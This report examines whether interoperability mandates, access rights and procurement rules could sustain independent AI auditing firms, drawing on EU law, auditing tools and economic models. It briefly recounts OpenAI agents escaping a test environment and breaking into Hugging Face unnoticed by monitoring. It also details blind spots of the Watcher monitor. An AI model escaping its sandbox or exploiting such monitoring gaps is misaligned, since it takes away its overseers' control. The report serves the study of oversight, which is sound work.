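# Interoperability mandates and independent AI auditing tools

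## What an interoperability mandate is, and what AI auditing tools need

An interoperability mandate is a rule, made by a government or a large buyer, that a product must work with other firms' products through a stated format, interface or data right. Regulators have mostly used such rules to help customers switch suppliers. The same rules might help outsiders inspect a product, since inspectors, like rivals, need access to it. For AI, the question is whether mandates would produce lasting inspection tools from companies that can support themselves on their revenue and are independent of the AI developers they inspect.

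AI developers do not always know what their own systems are doing, which is one reason it matters who else can examine them. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions in other software) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI found out a week later, because its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the terms of the one outside investigation that followed. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

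Few organisations do this work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists a handful of specialised private evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, and a few government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Most have little more access to a model than the public does, and they depend on the developer's goodwill for anything further.

### Four things a mandate can require

The simplest requirement is that a vendor save or export data in an open format, meaning a published layout that any firm may read and write. Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, has a mild version of this, which lets people ask for their personal data in a "structured, commonly used, machine-readable" form. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) places that right alongside Britain's Open Banking Standard in a worldwide trend towards mandated interoperability. But data can be machine-readable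 and still be hard to use. The OECD's *Data portability, interoperability and digital platform competition* (2021) explains that the recipient also needs the schema (which fields exist and what values they can take) and the semantics (what each field means). For example, a machine can read a column headed "status" and filled with 3s and 7s, but an outsider can't tell what the numbers mean.

An exported file is also a snapshot, whereas a live interface, or API, is a defined way for one program to request data or actions from another while both are running. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law on the largest platforms ("gatekeepers"), requires such an interface for messaging. Under Article 7, a gatekeeper must let competing services exchange texts with its users, then extend this to group chats within two years of its designation and to voice and video calls within four. It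 must publish the technical terms and meet any reasonable request within three months.

A right of access to data determines who may have the data but does not always specify how it is transferred. Article 6(8) of the same Act is its closest provision to an auditing rule. It lets advertisers and publishers demand, free of charge, the data they need to independently verify a gatekeeper's advertising, in a form that lets them run their own measurement tools. The right belongs to the gatekeeper's customers, who may authorise a third party to use it, so an auditor without such authorisation has no right to the data under this article.

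Article 6(7) requires equal treatment. The owner of an operating system or virtual assistant must give outside firms the same hardware and software features that its own services use. The European Commission says the purpose is to let third parties compete on equal terms. The rule is attractive because nobody has to list the features in advance. When the owner's product gains a feature, outsiders can claim it too. The owner may still take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the integrity of its system, which leaves room for disputes over what security requires.

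*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points to public procurement as another source of such rules, besides legislation. A government can refuse to buy an AI system unless it comes with documented interfaces, exportable logs and audit access.

### Three kinds of auditing tool

An AI auditing tool is software or a service that tests, monitors or inspects an AI system for someone other than the team that built it. Some tools test a model before release, some monitor it in use, and some examine the records afterwards, so they need access to quite different things.

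Goyal and colleagues built a fairness check, a typical pre-release test, to measure the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. They trained 1,650 small models with a wide range of gaps, then trained another neural network, a "probe", to estimate each gap from between 4 and 100 queries and the model's answers. They varied the number of queries, the probe's size and its access to the model's internals, and found that more queries and a larger probe helped more than deeper access. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a US government report, had already suggested that inputs and outputs may be enough to find unlawful discrimination.

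A fairness tester mainly needs permission to ask a model a great many questions, whereas a lie detector needs access to the model's internals. When Goyal and colleagues tried to tell lies from honest replies in four large language models, access to one layer's internal activations made the crucial difference. The fairness result comes from tiny models trained on synthetic data with five input features, so it is weak evidence about the big commercial systems. Still, the difference between the two tasks is a reason not to write one access rule for every test.

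A monitor watches an AI system in use and flags dangerous or improper behaviour. Apollo Research's *Watcher* does this for companies whose programmers use coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. When the agent tries to run a command or edit a file, Watcher intercepts the request. Fixed rules settle the obvious cases, a small, cheap AI model screens the rest, and a stronger model judges any that still look risky. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* reports that the rules alone settle 55% of actions and that the full system catches 93% of high-severity failures. Apollo measured the 93% figure itself, on a test set it made by planting failures in real sessions.

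Watcher must see each action before it happens, along with enough of the session to judge it. It gets this information through hooks, which are points where the agent's developer lets other software step in. The developer decides what each hook reveals, and Apollo Research's *Supported agents* documents some of the resulting problems. When several Codex agents work together, most messages between them are encrypted so that only the model provider can read them, and Watcher cannot review the instructions one agent gives another. In Claude Code, approving a risky command and then interrupting it produces the same signal as refusing it, so Watcher records a refusal even though the command may already have changed files. OpenAI builds its own review mode into Codex, and an equal-treatment rule would entitle Watcher to the same access as that mode. A file-format rule would not help with the encrypted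 messages.

Log analysis examines a system's behaviour after the event, using time-stamped records of what the system received, did and returned. Logs of long agent sessions are too bulky for people to read in full. Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* introduces a tool that uses language models to read them and explain where and why agents failed. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used Docent on agents taking TAU-bench, a customer-service test, and found that the benchmark's official agent had real test examples among its worked samples. The paper had to drop that agent from its analysis because the leak was found after the evaluation was finished.

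Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, set out what a usable log contains:

- the inputs, including the task, the rules, the available tools and any hidden system instructions;
- the execution, meaning every model response and tool call, with the results and error messages that came back;
- the outputs, including the final answer and how the grader marked it.

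Without the rules, for instance, nobody can tell whether the agent broke them. Failures found in the logs included agents refunding or charging customers more than double the correct amount. Three of the paper's authors have an interest in the conclusion because they work at Transluce or Apollo Research, which sell or supply such tools, but the documented cases are still persuasive.

Auditing tools need to read logs in different formats. Transluce maintains separate importers for logs from Inspect, Harbor and NeMo Gym, three systems for running agents. It also offers an AI agent that writes import scripts, which should make mismatched formats easier to handle, but the developer still has to share the logs.

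### An early count of the tools

Before agents like these spread, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, tried to count the tools available to auditors. Between August 2022 and September 2023 they gathered 390 tools from academic audits, news reports, government papers and searches of Google and GitHub, and sorted them by stage of the audit. They also interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations. Their definition of "tool" included checklists and statements of principles as well as software.

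They found 184 tools for setting and managing standards and 116 for analysing performance. Another 43 helped auditors discover harms, 42 helped them collect data, 13 supported advocacy, 12 gave controlled access to a company's models or data, and 2 helped communicate results. Some tools fall under more than one stage. By their count, the evaluation stages of an audit had six times as many tools as harms discovery, communication and advocacy combined. Auditors therefore had many tools for measuring a system but very little help deciding which system to examine or getting anyone to act on the results.

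The 12 access tools are the most relevant to mandates. For-profit companies had built three quarters of them, and the companies whose systems were being examined ran them voluntarily. Interviewees complained that Reddit and Twitter had begun charging heavily for their APIs. One journalist wanted an "inspectability API", a required and standardised channel for researchers to test a platform with different user profiles and locations. But the journalist was deeply sceptical of requiring one by law, because platforms forced to open an API had "somehow always made it impossible to do real accountability", and would have preferred legal protection for gathering data from outside the platform.

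The sample is limited because the researchers recruited interviewees largely through their own networks, searched in English, and looked only at publicly listed tools. The last restriction helps explain why 78% of the tools were free and open-source. Even so, that share is discouraging for anyone who expects a tool to support a business. A later review, *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), still judged the available tools and standards inadequate, but it relies partly on Ojewale and colleagues, so it is weaker confirmation than it seems.

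### From a mandate to an independent auditor

If a legislature required AI developers to provide an inspectability API, that would produce an independent auditor only if four more conditions were met. The developers would have to supply access that outsiders could use, somebody would have to build tools on it, and enough customers would have to pay for those tools. The vendor would also have to stay independent, which means being outside the inspected company's ownership and control and free to publish findings the company dislikes without losing its income or its access.

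Meyers (2026), in *Open Tech Platforms*, observes that the Digital Markets Act largely omits the technical and commercial arrangements needed to make its rights work. Firms need documentation, reliable service, stable interfaces and notice of changes before they will risk money on building something. Meyers wrote for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, in a project that had support or input from Apple, Amazon and Google, and also from smaller competitors such as Mozilla and DuckDuckGo. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* calls data portability "largely formal" without compatible formats or affordable transfer.

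The last link is also fragile, even for a vendor with its own customers. Apollo Research sells Watcher to companies that use coding agents, so it is in a better position than an evaluator that relies on a developer's invitations. But Watcher's hooks depend on Anthropic and OpenAI, and by default the AI models that do the judging also come from those two companies.

The middle links are about money. In an example with invented figures, a vendor wants to sell a monitoring service that covers five AI developers, at $50,000 per customer. If every developer has its own formats and interfaces, the vendor pays $400,000 for each connection. With a common interface, it pays $400,000 once, plus $40,000 to adapt to each developer. The example leaves out salaries and running costs.

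| | Separate connections | Common interface |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of covering five developers | $2,000,000 | $600,000 |
| Customers needed to recover it | 40 | 12 |
| Shortfall with eight customers | $1,600,000 | $200,000 |

A market of 40 customers can support one vendor with separate connections, or three with the common interface. A market of 12 to 39 customers can support a vendor only with the mandate. The real savings are probably smaller. Apollo Research says that supporting another coding agent generally means writing new hooks and an installer, while its policies and grading system carry over, so much of its work already applies to every agent.

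Now suppose only eight firms want the service. They bring in $400,000, which is too little for any vendor to survive on, with or without the mandate. The mandate cuts costs by $1.4 million but doesn't create demand, so a vendor would still need four more customers.

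## The case that required access creates independent auditors

Many people who want to inspect AI systems say that companies deny them access. When NTIA, a US government agency, invited comments on AI accountability, commenters named lack of access as one of the main barriers, according to its *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024). The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote that auditors "must be given resources that enable them to simulate the level of access" available to someone who had stolen the model. *Radical Proposal* (2021), an article from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, quotes Deb Raji, who studies algorithmic accountability. Raji said that outside auditors have had an important effect on AI systems but "are not afforded any legal protections."

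These people wanted better audits, and none of their remarks is about making money. An economic argument is needed to explain how required access could create a lasting independent auditor. An AI developer has reasons to refuse inspectors even when inspection would do more good than harm. Anyone thinking of building an inspection tool expects to be refused, and so doesn't invest. If a law guarantees access, the tool becomes worth building, and its maker no longer has to please the developer to stay in business.

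### Why owners welcome most add-ons

Economists have a good argument against forcing a product open, which is that its owner usually gains from opening it anyway. *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies* (Farrell and Weiser, 2003) illustrates this with a company that has a monopoly on a game console. If many firms compete to make games, the games are worth $100 to each person who buys the console. If the console maker takes over the games market, they are worth only $70, because the choice is worse or the prices are higher. Buyers will then pay $30 less for the console. If the company makes $20 per buyer from its games monopoly, it is $10 per buyer worse off than if it had left the games to others.

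Better add-ons make the platform (the product that other firms build on) more valuable, and the owner collects that value through the platform's price. Farrell and Weiser call this "internalizing complementary efficiencies". If this always held, access mandates would be mostly pointless, because owners would already have allowed every worthwhile tool. But Farrell and Weiser give eight exceptions, and several apply well to auditors.

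### Why they might refuse an auditor

Some add-ons threaten the platform they run on. Netscape's web browser made Windows more useful at first, but it could also have become a base for other software, which would have made it easier for customers to do without Windows. Microsoft saw this threat and set out to undermine Netscape. An AI developer that sells its own monitoring has a similar but weaker motive to block outside monitors.

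An owner can also wait until an outsider has built something, then demand it at a low price in exchange for access. The outsider may have to agree because it has already spent the money. Farrell and Weiser point out that the prospect of such a demand discourages the next inventor. Even a cheap common interface is of little use to a vendor if the developer can disconnect the vendor at will.

Fear of future rules can also keep a platform closed. In another of Farrell and Weiser's examples, an owner can earn $10 per customer by keeping all the add-ons in-house. Opening up would add either $6 or $12 to what customers will pay, with equal probability, and the owner can find out which only by trying. If it can close again after a disappointing trial, it should open, since it will earn $12 half the time and $10 the other half, an average of $11. If regulators would stop it from closing again, opening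 is worth only $9 on average, less than the $10 it earns by staying closed. An AI developer may likewise avoid starting an audit programme that regulators would not let it end. A mandate removes the choice, though the threat of one may make developers more cautious in the meantime.

The exception closest to auditing is in a footnote, where Farrell and Weiser observe that managers may keep outside products away to avoid having their own mistakes detected, even when this hurts the company.

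Farrell and Weiser were writing about games, browsers and telephones, so applying their account to auditors is an inference. It also leaves out what may be the biggest difference, which is that many of the people an audit protects never buy the AI system. A console maker gains from good games because the people who enjoy them also buy the console. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, give the example of Rotterdam, where the city used an algorithm for finding welfare fraud that frequently labelled immigrants as fraudsters. The people on welfare had no say in its use.

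Suppose, to use invented figures, that an audit makes an AI product worth $5 more to each buyer and spares other people $30 of harm, but costs the developer $10 in repairs and delays. The net benefit is $25, but the developer can charge only $5 more and has to spend $10, so it refuses the audit. On this reasoning, an auditor is the add-on that a developer has most reason to keep out, at least when the auditor is likely to find problems.

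A developer with a sound product can invite auditors in to prove it, and customers may then question why other developers don't. This probably explains some of today's voluntary access. But a developer that invites auditors also sets the terms, as OpenAI did for the outside investigation of its escaped agents.

### What happened when platforms opened up

Handheld computers give some idea of how much access can matter. *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation* (Boudreau, 2010) examines 21 handheld computing systems from 1990 to 2004. It estimates how two ways of opening a system each affected the rate at which new devices appeared: letting independent hardware firms build devices for it, and giving up control of the system itself. Granting independent firms more access sped up development by as much as five times. The effect depended on how much access the owner gave and how.

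A fivefold effect is large, even as the top of a range. But these owners chose to open their systems. A company does that when it expects outside devices to help sell its system, so Boudreau's cases are probably ones where the console argument worked. A developer forced to admit an auditor has no such reason to help. Farrell and Weiser list ways an unwilling owner can handicap outsiders, including interface design, release timing and price. Boudreau also measured new devices, not whether the firms that made them lasted.

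The American telephone network is a closer match, because its owner resisted opening it to other firms. AT&T made its customers rent their telephones from it. In the Carterfone decision and the orders that followed, the Federal Communications Commission required AT&T to let customers connect other firms' equipment. Farrell and Weiser credit this with opening the equipment market to competition. Forced access can therefore create a market for outsiders. However, AT&T's customers were already paying for telephones, and the rule let them spend the same money elsewhere. AI auditors may not have customers who already pay for audits.

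### Giving outsiders a legal right to look

Hartmann and colleagues argue that European law does not give researchers and civil society the access they need. Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, when an approved outside certifier assesses a high-risk system (a legal category that includes many recruitment tools), the developer must give the certifier access to its training and test data. On request, the certifier may also examine the trained model and its parameters. But developers of stand-alone high-risk systems generally assess the systems themselves, so no certifier examines them. Independent researchers get no access under the Act, although another EU law, the Digital Services Act, lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms.

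Hartmann and colleagues don't trust companies to check themselves. They cite research in which telling software developers to follow a code of ethics made no notable difference to what they did. A company can also choose, from the many measures of fairness, the one that makes its product look best. Outsiders have found faults that insiders missed or ignored, and they tend to learn more when they have more access. In a study of an algorithm used by Austria's employment service, the auditors had only documents and no independent way to verify them, while investigators in Rotterdam could vary the model's settings. Companies can also block audits that try to work around them. Facebook stopped AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, from studying Instagram with data donated by users, saying the project broke its terms of service.

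Some of this evidence complicates the case for mandates. *Gender Shades*, a well-known audit of face recognition, used interfaces that the companies already sold to the public, so no law was needed to provide access. Several of the products later worked better for Black women. Hartmann and colleagues also cite Wirecard, a German payments company that passed several audits before investigative journalists exposed it as a fraud. They take this as a reason to want inspectors who aren't tied to fixed procedures. That is reasonable, but Wirecard's auditors missed the fraud even though the company had given them access.

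The definition of an auditor is also a problem. Under Hartmann and colleagues' definition, a third-party auditor has no contract with the developer. Their examples are researchers, journalists, law firms, regulators and campaign groups, most of whom have some other source of income. A company that sold inspections to the developer's customers would also meet the definition, but the paper's argument doesn't depend on such companies existing. The argument is a good one for more outside scrutiny, but it does little to show whether anyone could make a living from auditing.

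Raji's proposal is more specific about how access would work. It has three parts:

- a national system for reporting incidents, which would help decide what to audit first;
- an oversight board that certifies auditors, sets standards and supervises audits;
- a legal requirement to give certified auditors data, with a regulator arranging the access.

Raji suggested the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, as the regulator, because it already has legal powers to obtain information from companies and could share that access with qualified auditors. She also wanted auditors protected from retaliation, since some companies had used anti-hacking laws and civil suits against people who gathered data on their systems. She called all this "step zero" and conceded that the field had no professional code of conduct or agreed standard for a thorough audit.

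The regulator's role is the best part of the plan. A developer that controls access may refuse to readmit an auditor that publishes something embarrassing, so having a public body decide lets auditors criticize developers freely. However, Stanford HAI's account of the proposal doesn't explain who would pay the auditors, and none of the plan's three parts provides income.

### What a guarantee of access is worth

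*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models how a company's bargaining position changes when a platform can no longer turn it away. The company provides an AI agent that shops, books or writes messages inside a person's online account, and the platform that hosts the account may want to remove the agent. The model is about agents that do errands, but it can be extended to auditing by treating the user as a business that buys an AI system, the agent provider as an auditor the business hires, and the platform as the AI developer.

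In Zhang and Xu's model, the user, the agent provider and the platform each invest in things that are useful mainly on this platform. They can't contract over these investments beforehand, and they bargain afterwards over the value they have produced together. Zhang and Xu assume that each party's investment makes the others' more productive, and that an agent provider that invests more also creates less risk for everyone else. Each party receives its Shapley value, which is the average of what it adds over every order in which the three could join.

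Let V be the value that all three produce together, and W what the user and the agent provider could produce if the platform refused to cooperate. In a simplified version, where no other pair can produce anything, the shares are:

- user and agent provider: V/3 + W/6 each;
- platform: V/3 − W/3.

If the platform can block the agent, W is zero. With V at $120, each party gets $40. If the law protects the agent's access and W is $60, the user and the agent provider get $50 each and the platform gets $20. The platform can still refuse to help, but that threat is much weaker.

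An agent provider that expects a bigger share will invest more. But it doesn't bear all the harm its agent might do to the platform or to other people, so an unlimited right of access gives it too little reason to be careful. Zhang and Xu therefore propose certification. An agent that meets a standard for things like security, record-keeping and the user's permission gets protected access, and the platform may turn away any agent that doesn't. In the $120 example, the certificate is worth $10 to the agent provider, so the provider will get it only if the extra cost is less than $10.

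Zhang and Xu also ran the full model with numbers they chose for illustration:

| Rule | Agent provider's investment | Welfare lost compared with the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Platform may refuse any agent | 1.01 | 19.5% |
| User may admit any agent | 1.08 | 17.5% |
| Platform must admit certified agents | 1.96 | 9.5% |
| Ideal outcome | 1.89 | 0% |

Across 14 variations of the model, the agent provider always invested less when the platform could refuse it, and certification did better than both alternatives in 13. This is decent support for the idea that the power to refuse discourages outsiders. But a plain right of access raised the agent provider's investment by only about 7%, so access may not be enough, even in a model built to study it. Most of the improvement came from the certification standard, which forces the provider to spend more if it wants protection. Zhang and Xu add that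 the best standard requires the provider to spend more than it would choose to in return for access, so a regulator might have to offer subsidies or other inducements.

The model also fits auditing only loosely. A better shopping agent creates more value for everyone to share, whereas a better auditor finds more faults, which may hurt the developer. An AI developer therefore has a stronger motive to refuse access than the platform in the model, which makes legal protection more important and a dispute over it more likely. The model assumes that users want the agent, but whether they want AI audits is one of the main uncertainties. And because the agent's rights come from its user, a journalist or campaign group that isn't acting for a customer would gain nothing.

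Someone would also have to do the certifying. Platforms know their own systems best, but Zhang and Xu warn that a platform could use safety requirements to keep rivals out. When the platform competes with the outsider, they favour independent certifiers under public oversight, much like Raji's board.

### What mandates should have produced

If this view is right, inspection tools should have appeared after a government or a large buyer forced a product open, especially where the owner had been refusing outsiders. The toolmakers should have stayed in business, outside the owner's control, and kept their access after publishing things the owner disliked. They should also have found faults that the owner had missed or hidden. Where owners opened their products voluntarily, outsiders should have built mostly things that helped sell the product and few tools for finding its faults.

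The claim that required access creates independent inspectors would be weaker if access rules had been in force for years and had produced mainly repair shops and switching services, or if independent inspectors had done just as well without a mandate. Inspectors appearing after a mandate wouldn't be enough to prove the claim. A scandal that pushes a legislature to require access may also convince customers that they need an inspector, in which case the tools would have sold without the mandate. Better evidence would come from comparing similar products with and without a mandate, or from seeing what happens to inspectors when an owner withdraws access.

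## Two rival answers: paying customers first, or voluntary standards

Supporters of required access think auditors struggle because AI developers can refuse them access. Others think auditors mainly lack customers, and that developers will grant access once somebody important enough demands an audit. A third group thinks audit methods are still too immature to write into law, and that voluntary standards will get auditors access sooner and more safely.

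### Customers who insist on an audit

When a company needs audited accounts, it hires an accounting firm and agrees to show it the books in whatever software the company uses. They don't need a law requiring a common file format. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential acquirers, security testers and product laboratories under controlled terms, and proposes that AI developers do the same.

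Developers might agree to an audit if enough of their customers insisted. In the earlier invented case, an audit was worth $5 to each buyer and cost the developer $10 per buyer, so the developer refused it. Suppose the developer has 1,000 buyers and earns $20 from each, or $20,000. With an audit it would earn $15 from each, or $15,000. If insurers won't cover 300 of the buyers for an unaudited product, and those buyers threaten to leave, refusing the audit would reduce the developer's earnings to $14,000, so it lets the auditor in. The audit becomes worthwhile for the developer once more than a quarter of the buyers insist on it, and the rest get an audited product too.

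Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, now runs AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for audits but doesn't carry them out. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that Brundage expects several groups to push for audits. Big companies may want proof that a model works as promised. Insurers that cover businesses against disruption could require an audit of any AI those businesses depend on. Investors may want to know what risks they are taking on, and a publicly traded developer that skipped audits could face shareholder lawsuits after a costly failure.

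A single audit can also serve many buyers, so they do not each have to investigate the model. If something goes wrong later, a buyer can use the audit to show that it took reasonable care.

This view is compatible with a law that requires audits, since such a law creates customers. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) quotes a commenter who said companies have few incentives to commission outside audits "unless required by law or demanded by their clients or partners." This view also explains why a common interface couldn't save the hypothetical monitoring vendor with only eight customers.

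The comparison with accounting works best when the company being inspected hires the inspector. A small software firm that buys Apollo Research's Watcher can't make OpenAI reveal the encrypted messages of OpenAI's coding agents. A government or a very large company might be able to, but journalists and campaign groups have no contract to bargain over.

A developer that hires its own auditor may also choose a lenient one. Another commenter quoted by NTIA thought that market incentives "likely tilt towards incentivizing lax audits", if they have any effect at all. Some developers would feel little market pressure. *Frontier AI Auditing* concedes that "markets alone face limitations" and gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which doesn't prioritise selling to businesses or releasing products. People who never buy the product, like the welfare recipients in Rotterdam, can't put pressure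 on a developer by refusing to buy it.

Even a strict auditor can only examine what it finds or is given. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, and an auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. The top two levels aren't yet feasible. An employee could switch off a safety feature, or carry a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) out of a data centre on a USB stick, and an auditor might never know, whether it works under a contract or has a right of access.

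To prevent lenient auditing, the paper proposes a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the US board that oversees accounting firms. It also proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties, and that standard terms stop developers from shopping around for a favourable verdict. For developers that face little market pressure, it recommends that governments require audits of the AI they buy, and it discusses a general legal requirement as a further step. These proposals are sensible, but they rely on government for much of the demand that the market was supposed to provide.

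Some of the paper's co-authors work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, and two work for the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer. The insurer has also donated to AVERI, and Brundage told Kahn that the insurer sees audits as a way to check compliance with the standards it writes. This is some evidence that insurers are interested in audits, though donating to a campaign for audits doesn't show that they would buy them.

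### Public auditors for the most sensitive tests

Some tests may be too important to leave to an auditor that the developer picks and pays. *Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 conference paper by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, looks at who carries out audits in nine areas: aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. All the cases except online platforms are American. The paper scores each area on seven factors, shown here with the results for nuclear cybersecurity.

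| Factor | How they measured it | Nuclear cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the risk | Length of international standards, and share still in development | Medium |
| Possible harm to outsiders | Ratings in a national risk register | High |
| Public attention | Google News results over five years | High (43 million) |
| Market size and concentration | Industry revenue and how few firms share it | High |
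| Difficulty of checking | How invasive the audit is | Medium |
| Sensitivity of the information | Government secrecy classifications | High |
| Rarity of the skills | Auditors' salaries | Medium ($122,000) |

Uncertainty, possible harm, difficulty of checking and sensitive information all favour a public auditor because they make independence more important. A concentrated market does too, because a government can inspect a few large firms more easily than thousands of small ones. Public attention helps the government get the staff and money it needs. But private firms can usually expand faster when there are many audits to do.

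Stein and colleagues turn this into three steps. The first is to ask whether the audit is critical enough to need an auditor the inspected company hasn't chosen. The second is to work out who has the skills, staff and access to do it, or could acquire them efficiently. The third is to match the audit to a public body, an outside expert appointed by one, an auditor hired by the company, or the company's own staff.

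At nuclear plants, public bodies judge the results and share the work of collecting evidence with plant staff. Private parties do most of the auditing of radio devices and company accounts. There are too many of these for officials to examine each one, the potential harm is lower, and auditors can check them without long trials.

Stein and colleagues would give public bodies a direct role in testing advanced AI when the tests concern critical risks, such as threats to national security, and need sensitive information or access to a model's internals (white-box access if full, grey-box if partial). A supervised private market could handle audits of developers' governance, most security audits, and standardised black-box tests, in which the tester sends inputs and sees only the outputs.

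This division is plausible, and it means that the riskiest tests don't depend on finding a customer. But Stein and colleagues estimate that it would require hundreds of full-time staff in a country like the United States. They base this on an American generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024, and the industry has grown since then. They also admit that public bodies can be inflexible and that shortages of staff, skills and access have held back AI audits before.

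The evidence behind the split is fairly thin. Nine cases can show a pattern in who does the auditing, but Stein and colleagues didn't measure whether the audits worked. They assume that an arrangement suited to an industry's risks will work. Their scores also depend on rough substitutes, such as news results for public concern, and they acknowledge that the size of AI's risks is disputed.

Public auditors would still need access, which Stein and colleagues want governments to require by law. Public auditing would also leave private firms with a smaller market, at least at first. In several of the nine areas, including aviation and medical products, officials learned enough from their access to write standard procedures, and private auditors later took over some of the work. An AI auditing business might therefore have to wait for the government to work out how to audit AI systems.

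### Standards that companies choose to adopt

Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024) reported that NTIA's 2023 request for comments on AI accountability drew more than 1,400 replies. Several business groups opposed compulsory outside audits. TechNet (2023), whose members include leading AI developers, called them "premature". It said AI auditing lacked a well-established system of credentials, and that some developers' internal audits "far surpass third-party options". It also feared that forcing audits on an immature market could lead to security threats, stolen trade secrets and inaccurate reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) wanted more research, standardisation and practitioners first.

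These groups represent companies that would have to undergo or pay for the audits. But TechNet had a point about credentials. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* still recommended that the field create an accreditation programme.

Supporters of voluntary standards also worry that a law will preserve today's methods after they stop being useful. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, called voluntary frameworks "more adaptable, dynamic, and effective" for a fast-changing technology.

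Europe's experience with map data supports this. The INSPIRE Directive of 2007 required EU governments to publish environmental maps and measurements in common formats. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes how specifications meant for static files fitted badly with live sensors. The Netherlands had to build expensive extra interfaces for its air-quality monitoring. Spain spent €48 million converting its land records, then ran into trouble with modern cloud systems. A legislature that wrote a log format for chatbots in 2023 could easily have made the same mistake by leaving no field for the files an AI agent changes.

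However, by 2023 people could reach more than 95% of the required datasets through a single EU portal. Faveri and colleagues also blame some of INSPIRE's failures on its non-binding technical guidelines, which let countries produce data of uneven quality. The directive was too rigid about formats and too weak on enforcement, so its record is a better argument for a well-designed mandate than for no mandate.

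In another of their cases, officials set a rule before anyone could reliably test compliance. In 2011 the European Commission defined a nanomaterial as one in which at least half the particles measure between 1 and 100 nanometres. Laboratories had no validated way to check this, and different techniques put identical materials in different categories. The EU then funded NanoDefine, a project with 29 partners, which evaluated more than 40 measuring methods, wrote 23 standard procedures and built software to help classify materials, which hundreds of organisations have used.

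The early definition caused confusion, as critics of mandates would expect. But it also created a need for an inspection tool, and a publicly funded project built one. Because of that funding, the case doesn't show that a rule can support an independent business.

The internet is perhaps the best-known success for standards that engineers developed from the bottom up. In the 1980s, France and other European countries backed OSI, a set of network standards developed through a formal international process. It lost to TCP/IP, which engineers improved by building it and seeing what worked. But the US Department of Defense had adopted TCP/IP as a standard in 1980, and Faveri and colleagues think government purchasing helped it win. If so, TCP/IP won partly through a different kind of mandate. They also doubt that the market alone would have produced an open network.

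Security is another concern, because an interface that gives inspectors access may also let attackers in. Connected AI systems also give attackers more chances to steal data or tamper with messages between agents. Microsoft has complained about having to give outside security firms access to Windows, and Google has raised similar objections to opening Android. Faveri and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from telecommunications. After Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the United States in 2013, engineers kept networks connected but moved towards systems that check every user and device continuously. NTIA cites a proposal to let auditors run specific queries on a company's data without receiving all of it. Such measures reduce the danger, though they add work and won't suit every test.

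The main weakness of voluntary standards is that companies can ignore them, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to do so. Faveri and colleagues expect established AI firms to protect their closed systems, a conclusion made more notable by their report's financial support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) had already written in *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* that interoperability won't "emerge spontaneously from market forces alone." They suggest using government purchasing and tax benefits to encourage open standards, and think direct mandates could work but would be hard to design and enforce.

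Voluntary standards can spread quickly when they help companies sell products. In 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI systems to outside tools and data, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted it. Faveri and colleagues consider this real progress but question whether such protocols are truly open or mainly strengthen the companies behind them. The protocol's success is also weak evidence that voluntary standards would work for auditing, since developers have less to gain from inspectors than from tools.

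One reply is that inspection can also be good for business. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023) gives the example of companies that volunteer for outside audits to attract customers, and calls this a market-based approach. But a voluntary standard then depends on demanding buyers, just as the customers-first view does. Without them, developers can keep calling audits premature while too few auditors get the work they need to improve.

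NTIA nevertheless supported requiring independent evaluations "where warranted". It accepted missing standards and high costs as real objections and cited a Chamber of Commerce estimate of hundreds of thousands of dollars per audit. It thought governments could manage the cost by sharing the work of writing standards and helping companies comply. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests avoiding outdated methods by setting what an audit must achieve and letting auditors change how they do it. A law could likewise require usable access and leave the format to a standards body, though somebody would still have to stop that body from choosing a format that suits the developers.

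### What the disagreement turns on

The three views make different predictions about what happens when outsiders try to inspect a product, and experience in other industries can test them.

- **Do mandates produce inspection tools?** Supporters of required access expect new tools where owners had kept outsiders away. If customers matter more, tools should appear mainly where people were already willing to pay, with or without a mandate. Supporters of voluntary standards expect required formats to fall behind the technology.
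- **Can inspectors trust the records?** A company can hand over a complete-looking file in the correct format and still leave out what matters. If this happens often, inspectors need ways to test the product itself.
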